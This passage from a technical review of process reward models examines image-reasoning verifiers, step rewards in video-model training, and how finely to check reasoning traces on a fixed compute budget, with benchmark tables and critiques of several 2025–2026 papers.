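| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| QWEN-VL-PRM-7B | 58.6 | – |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | – |
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.0 | – |
| EVPV-PRM | 62.1 | 67.5 |

Without the extracted facts, EVPV-PRM scored about the same as VisualPRM, so nearly all of its lead comes from the facts. Replacing them with an ordinary caption gave a score of 63.4. Shuffling them so that values and objects no longer matched gave 59.8, which is worse than using no facts. Accurate, structured facts therefore matter more than extra text about the image.

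The results provide little evidence about shrinking the scores, the most distinctive part of the method. On this benchmark, a step passes if its score is above zero. Since $\alpha$ is always positive, multiplying by it can't change whether a step passes. The gains must come from the simpler idea of showing the verifier the extracted facts.

The prompt also changes scores by several points. GPT-4o mini scored 57.9 in the earlier tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues and 53.6 here, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 and 57.2. Most of the prompted judges' gains from EVPV are no larger than these differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge in the table, dates from 2025, and more recent frontier models would probably do better.

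Shrinking the scores can affect best-of-N selection, which depends on their size. The table gives the plain average across six benchmarks, with eight solutions per question.

| Generator | One solution (%) | VisualPRM (%) | EVPV-PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

The paper's overall scores don't equal these averages, and by those scores EVPV-PRM leads by only 0.3 points with the smallest generator. With that generator, EVPV-PRM was 7.8 points better on MathVista but 6.3 points worse on the image-only version of MathVerse, where checking the reading of the diagram ought to help most. VisualPRM's results also match those in its original paper, so the two verifiers probably chose from different sets of solutions. A fair test would have both rank the same solutions.

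### Step rewards in training

The experiments so far use step scores to judge finished solutions. In *ProcessThinker*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) used step scores to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer questions about videos. They first taught the model to write its reasoning in marked steps, then compared three rewards in reinforcement learning.

| Training | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average (%) |
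|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.89 | 65.60 | 25.20 | 71.50 | 56.30 |
| Step format only | 58.78 | 64.48 | 23.57 | 68.50 | 53.83 |
| Outcome reward | 60.78 | 67.36 | 27.86 | 74.20 | 57.55 |
| Outcome and process reward | 61.67 | 67.52 | 27.86 | 74.60 | 57.91 |
| Process reward | 63.33 | 68.48 | 31.67 | 75.40 | 59.72 |

Process reward scored highest on all four benchmarks. It averaged 59.72%, 2.17 points above outcome reward's 57.55%, and nearly half of that gain came from VideoMathQA.

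This ablation tests a way of training, not a way of evaluating reasoning. Its only measure is the trained model's final answers, so it can't show whether the step scores located mistakes or agreed with people. The process reward doesn't check whether a step is valid, either. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of up to six steps and averaged the success rates:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

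where $c_i$ is the share of continuations from step $i$ that reach the right answer. If a trace like the misread bar had success rates of 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, its process reward would be 0.31, whereas its outcome reward would be 0. In practice it would get no partial credit, because Wu and colleagues replaced any process reward below 0.5 with a small penalty. The reward is therefore less gradual than the formula suggests. It also requires up to 24 extra continuations for every response, so the comparison with outcome reward doesn't hold computation equal.

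Li, Sun and Zhao avoid this drawback by comparing the model's intermediate results with stored reference steps. They count the matches only when the final answer is right, so the step reward can distinguish between two correct solutions but gives no credit for good work that follows a misreading. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points over the original Qwen3-VL models across the models and benchmarks they report, though this figure also includes the effect of other changes to the training.

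In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) likewise found that adding step scores worked better than judging answers alone, and that the quality of the steps mattered more than the length of the reasoning. But their step labels depended partly on the answer. When GPT-4o rated a step neutral, the researchers labelled it correct if the solution ended in the right answer and wrong if it didn't.

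### Text-only findings without a test on images

Several of the main findings from text have not yet been tested directly on images. None of the experiments above compares reading a whole trace in one pass with checking each step in a separate call. Separate calls helped on text partly because the model only had to check one inference at a time. They may help less with a misread chart, because a verifier that reads the April bar as 70 could do so in every call.

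The experiment that separated the effect of finer labels from that of cleaner ones also has no counterpart for images. VisualPRM and its ORM both learned from labels that depend on the final answer, and VisualProcessBench's human labels were used only for testing. So it's unclear how much a PRM for images would gain from careful human labels, or whether an ORM would do as well if its labels also depended on the steps.

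The generative ORM, the strongest verifier on text outside mathematics, is also missing from the image comparisons. The ORMs in those comparisons were either a model trained to give a verdict without writing out a check or, in the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the score of the last step. The PRM's lead over these doesn't show that it would beat a generative verifier that can see the image.

Long traces are another gap, because most solutions in VisualProcessBench have fewer than 15 steps. The benchmark can't show whether false alarms build up over hundreds of steps, or how verifiers judge a trace in which the model goes back to the image and corrects its own reading. It's also unclear how often a solution reaches the right answer about an image despite a faulty step. On text, that rate depended heavily on problem difficulty. The closest figure, 15% from Huang and colleagues, comes from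 a judge that was not given the images. VisualProcessBench already has the human step labels and reference answers needed for a better estimate.

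## How finely should a trace be checked on a fixed computing budget?

A verifier can score a trace once at the end, after every step, or at any interval in between. On a fixed budget, using more computation for checking leaves less for generating candidate solutions. The best interval therefore depends on how much computation a check takes as well as how accurate it is.

### What a check costs

Running a model with $P$ parameters over $T$ tokens takes about $2PT$ arithmetic operations. A classifier PRM can score every step while reading a finished trace once, so scoring the steps takes hardly more computation than giving the whole trace a single score. The interval between checks starts to matter when the verifier writes out its checks, when each step gets its own call, or when the scores guide a solution that the generator is still writing.

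Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the computation needed to check whole solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Writing 32 solutions with a 32-billion-parameter model took $2.0\times10^{16}$ operations. Scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier added 2%, while checking each one once with a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier added about 155%. The classifier needed little computation partly because it was small and partly because the researchers removed the generator's long "thinking" text before scoring.

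Choosing the solution with the highest classifier score gave 60.8% accuracy, less than the 66.6% from majority voting. Weighting each solution's vote by its classifier score gave 68.8%. The generative verifier was more accurate than such combinations of voting and scoring only at budgets above $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations, roughly enough to generate 35 solutions and score them with the classifier.

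When the verifier is much larger than the generator, generating more solutions can be a better use of computation than scoring them. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Majority voting over 25 solutions took an estimated 44.6 trillion operations per problem and averaged 56.2% across five benchmarks. Voting over five solutions, weighted by the PRM's scores, took an estimated 52.0 trillion operations and averaged 54.5%.

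Separate calls are expensive because each one rereads the earlier steps. If a trace has $K$ steps of equal length, one pass reads $K$ steps' worth of text, while separate calls read

$$1+2+\dots+K = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

If a checker rereads all the earlier steps each time it checks a new one, it reads 55 steps for a ten-step trace instead of 10, unless it stores its earlier processing. Fang and colleagues found that checking the 400 grade-school solutions in *ProcessBench* paragraph by paragraph with GoV cost 36 cents, compared with 10 cents in one pass. GoV can reduce this cost by merging steps into larger blocks.

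### Stopping at the first error

A verifier that stops at the first error avoids some of these calls. If the first error in a ten-step trace is equally likely to occur at any step, the verifier on average makes 5.5 calls instead of 10 and processes 22 steps of text instead of 55. A sound trace still needs all ten calls, so stopping early helps most when most candidates are wrong.

However, because the verifier stops at the first error, it would miss the correction in step 4 of the pens trace. This does no harm if the task is to find the first mistake, but in best-of-N selection it can discard a right answer. A verifier could make one more call after finding an error, to check whether a later step corrects it. In the ten-step example, this would raise the average for a faulty trace from 5.5 calls to 6.5.

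### Variable-Granularity Search

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, turned the interval between checks into a parameter, $g$. Their method, Variable-Granularity Search (VG-Search), joins best-of-N selection with beam search, in which a verifier repeatedly scores partial solutions and keeps only the best. It works as follows:

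1. Write $B_1 \times B_2$ opening steps.
2. Score all these candidates and keep the best $B_1$.
3. Extend each survivor by $g-1$ steps without checking.
4. Write $B_2$ alternatives for the next step of each survivor.
5. Return to stage 2, and repeat until the solutions are complete.

With $g = 1$, the method has no stage 3 and is ordinary beam search. When $g$ equals the length of the whole solution, Chen and colleagues treat it as best-of-N selection. The two are identical only if $B_2 = 1$, because otherwise groups of candidates share everything except their last step.

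For solutions of $L$ steps, the generator writes about

$$B_1\,(g-1+B_2)\,\frac{L}{g}$$

steps in total. With $B_1 = 16$, $B_2 = 4$ and $L = 12$, the totals are:

| Interval $g$ | Steps written | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (beam search) | 768 | 768 |
| 2 | 480 | 384 |
| 3 | 384 | 256 |
| 4 | 336 | 192 |

The generator writes fewer steps because the verifier discards 48 of the 64 candidates before the generator extends the rest. If the generator extended all 64 by $g$ steps before each check, it would write 768 steps whatever the value of $g$.

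The best interval depended on the generator and the budget. On the 500 MATH test problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM did best on small budgets when the PRM checked every step. On larger budgets, checking every third step gave the highest accuracy, about four points above checking every step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a 7-billion-parameter PRM did best on medium and large budgets when the PRM checked every second step, and checking every fourth step lowered its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step.

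The effect of difficulty is less clear. Harder MATH problems needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, which is harder still, all three pairs tended to do better with less frequent checks when the budget was medium or large. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helps more on AIME, or that the PRM's step scores are less reliable there.

They then chose $g$ separately for each difficulty level and number of candidates, using 250 other MATH problems. The table shows accuracy on the 500 test problems. DVTS is a version of beam search that keeps its candidates more diverse.

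| Candidates | Beam search (%) | DVTS (%) | Best-of-N (%) | VG-Search (%) | VG-Search's computation relative to beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 51% |
| 128 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 90.1 | 51% |
| 256 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 59% |

The lead over DVTS is only two to five problems, so the stronger result is the saving in computation. The headline gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from choosing $g$ on the test problems, and the largest gain is 3.2 points when $g$ is chosen on other problems. MATH also labels its problems by difficulty, which a user would otherwise have to estimate.

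The compute estimates are too low because they count each verifier call as if the PRM processed a single token. If the PRM reads every new token once, its compute is proportional to the length of the generated text. The relative saving from a larger $g$ then stays the same, but comparisons between verifiers change. Chen and colleagues found that on large budgets, a 7-billion-parameter PRM used every second step beat a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM used at every step. In the example above, with a 7-billion-parameter generator and the same number of candidates, the first option uses about 37% less compute by their accounting, but about 3% more when the text the PRM reads is counted.

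### GRACE and the number of candidates

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, tried to derive the best interval mathematically. Their model is called GRACE, but has nothing to do with the faithfulness test of the same name. Its $g$ also runs the other way from the one in VG-Search, with 0 for one check per solution and 1 for a check at every step. With a total budget $C$, the number of candidates is

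$$N(g) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{gen}} + c_0 + c_1 g}$$

where $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of writing one solution, $c_0$ is the fixed cost of checking it, and $c_1$ is the extra cost of checking every step. With $C = 100$, $C_{\text{gen}} = 1$, $c_0 = 0.1$ and $c_1 = 0.9$, checking whole solutions allows $100/1.1$, or 90 complete candidates. Checking every step allows $100/2$, or 50.

Losing 40 candidates matters more when the generator is rarely right. If each candidate has a 2% chance of being correct, at least one of 90 is correct 84% of the time, and at least one of 50 only 64% of the time. If the whole-solution verifier picks a correct candidate 60% of the time when one exists, the step verifier would need to do so 79% of the time to match its overall accuracy. If each candidate has a 30% chance of being correct, both sets almost certainly contain a correct solution, and even a small gain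 in verifier accuracy outweighs the loss of 40 candidates.

GRACE's own formula for success doesn't capture this limit. If $\delta$ is the chance that a candidate is correct and $P_{\text{sel}}$ the chance that the verifier selects a correct one, the formula is

$$F = 1-(1-\delta)^{N(g)}\,(1-P_{\text{sel}})$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, 50 candidates and $P_{\text{sel}} = 0.5$, the formula gives 82%, although a correct candidate exists only 64% of the time. The 82% is too high because a verifier can't select a correct solution that the generator didn't produce.

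Krasniqi and colleagues use the model to predict a threshold budget, above which finer checking wins. They say that the threshold is lower for harder problems, but their theorem has it falling as $\delta$ rises, which means lower for easier problems. Their measurements on MATH don't show a switch between budgets either:

| Accuracy (%) | Easy, 4 candidates | Easy, 32 candidates | Hard, 4 candidates | Hard, 32 candidates |
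|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with an ORM | 88.3 | 89.7 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| Beam search with a PRM | 85.7 | 87.4 | 43.8 | 63.1 |
| Adaptive granularity | 88.1 | 90.2 | 45.3 | 65.9 |

The ORM did better on easy problems and the PRM on hard ones at both budgets, though according to the paper's text, the PRM did better across all difficulty levels at the larger budget. The verifiers also come from different models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity.

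The adaptive method estimates a problem's difficulty and sets $g$ accordingly. It scored 78.5% on MATH, 91.8% on GSM8K and 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.1%, 90.4% and 33.3% for beam search with a PRM. The gain on AIME is one problem out of 30. Adapting to difficulty looks useful here, but the results give little support to the formula behind the method.

### Is finer checking always more accurate?

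GRACE assumes that a verifier becomes more accurate as it checks more finely. But when the task was to accept or reject whole traces, PRMs fell further behind ORMs as traces grew longer, which contradicts this assumption. Finer checks can also do slightly worse on short solutions, as PARC did with one model on GSM8K. The assumption may hold better for finding wrong sections, since length affected the PRMs in DeltaBench less than it affected the judges.

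In GRACE, finer checking raises accuracy but reduces the number of candidates. If finer checking lowers accuracy instead, both effects are harmful, and one check per solution is best at any budget. A more realistic model would let accuracy depend on the length of the trace and the verifier's false-alarm rate. The best interval might then lie between the finest checking and one check per solution.

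### Checking the whole proof before its parts

A verifier can also start with a coarse check and look more closely only when needed, as PRO does with doubtful steps. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, proposed a simpler scheme for proofs:

1. Check the whole proof and reject it if there is a serious error.
2. If it passes, split it in half and check each half, with the full proof as context.
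3. If both halves pass, split them again and repeat, up to a set number of rounds.

Three rounds take at most $1+2+4 = 7$ checks. A proof with an obvious error needs only one, so the finer checks go to proofs that have passed the coarser ones. The verifier can also account for recoveries, because it sees the full proof, and small slips that the proof later corrects count as minor under its prompt.

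The table compares this scheme with a single pass and with 12 passes over the whole proof, which is rejected if any pass rejects it. F1 here combines the share of sound proofs accepted with the share of faulty proofs rejected, regardless of whether the error is located.

| Model | Method | F1 | Tokens per proof | Time (s) | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | One pass | 0.78 | 2,976 | 6.2 | $0.0060 |
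| GPT-5 mini | 12 passes | 0.87 | 35,676 | 78.6 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5 mini | Whole, then parts | 0.85 | 7,147 | 14.8 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One pass | 0.52 | 3,089 | 12.6 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 passes | 0.77 | 40,666 | 127.0 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Whole, then parts | 0.79 | 11,680 | 31.2 | $0.0049 |

The token counts give input tokens less weight because they cost less. With GPT-5 mini, the mixed scheme gained most of the benefit of 12 passes for a fifth of the price. On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, it rejected 84.2% of the faulty proofs, compared with about 68% for a single pass, but accepted 85.7% of the sound ones, compared with 92.3%.

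Some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 mini had rejected but the benchmark called sound, and found critical errors in 10 and minor ones in 6. Of 20 such rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless, so extra checks by a weak verifier still produce false alarms. The review covered only these disagreements, so it could raise the verifiers' scores but not lower them.

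The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write and revise solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without a verifier, it earned 13 of 42 points using 129,000 tokens. With revisions after 12-pass checks, it earned 17 points using 1.31 million tokens, and with the mixed scheme, which allowed up to four rounds, it earned 22 points using 985,000 tokens. Most of the gain came from one problem, on which the score rose from 0 to 7, so the ranking of the two schemes could easily change with other problems.

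### Combining step correctness with predicted success

Another mixed design checks every step but also predicts how the whole solution will end. Fadeeva and colleagues use a PRM to estimate $V$, the chance that a step is correct, and a second verifier trained on rollout labels to estimate $Q$, the chance of reaching the right answer from there. The generator proposes a next step, and the method accepts it with probability

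$$w = (VQ)^{\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes acceptance stricter. If $V = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.5$, the method accepts the step 45% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 2% of the time with $\alpha = 5$. After five rejections, it picks one of the five proposals at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and the estimated computation per MATH problem.

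| Method | Accuracy (%) | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 56.2 | 44.6 |
| Vote weighted by the product of step scores, 25 solutions | 59.4 | 253.1 |
| Beam search on $V$ | 46.0 | 338.9 |
| Beam search on $Q$ | 58.7 | 211.4 |
| Both scores, $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1 | 290.2 |

Beam search on step correctness alone did worse overall than writing a single solution, while using about 160 times as much computation. It helped on MATH but hurt on the science, common-sense and logic questions. Solutions averaged only three to ten steps, so long traces can't explain the losses. In one example, the search kept computing correct terms of a number sequence and never started the proof it needed. Predicting whether a solution will succeed helps because it gives correct but unproductive steps like these a lower score.

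Combining the scores helped less when the method already sampled steps at random. With $\alpha = 10$, $V$ alone averaged 61.8%, and $Q$ alone averaged 62.4%, 0.7 points below the two combined. The compute estimate for the combined method also assumes that the two verifiers share most of their computation. The researchers ran them separately, which would take about 470 trillion operations by the same formula. Weighting votes by the lowest step score instead of the product raised the average for weighted voting from 59.4% to 61.1%, closing nearly half of its gap to the combined method without extra computation.
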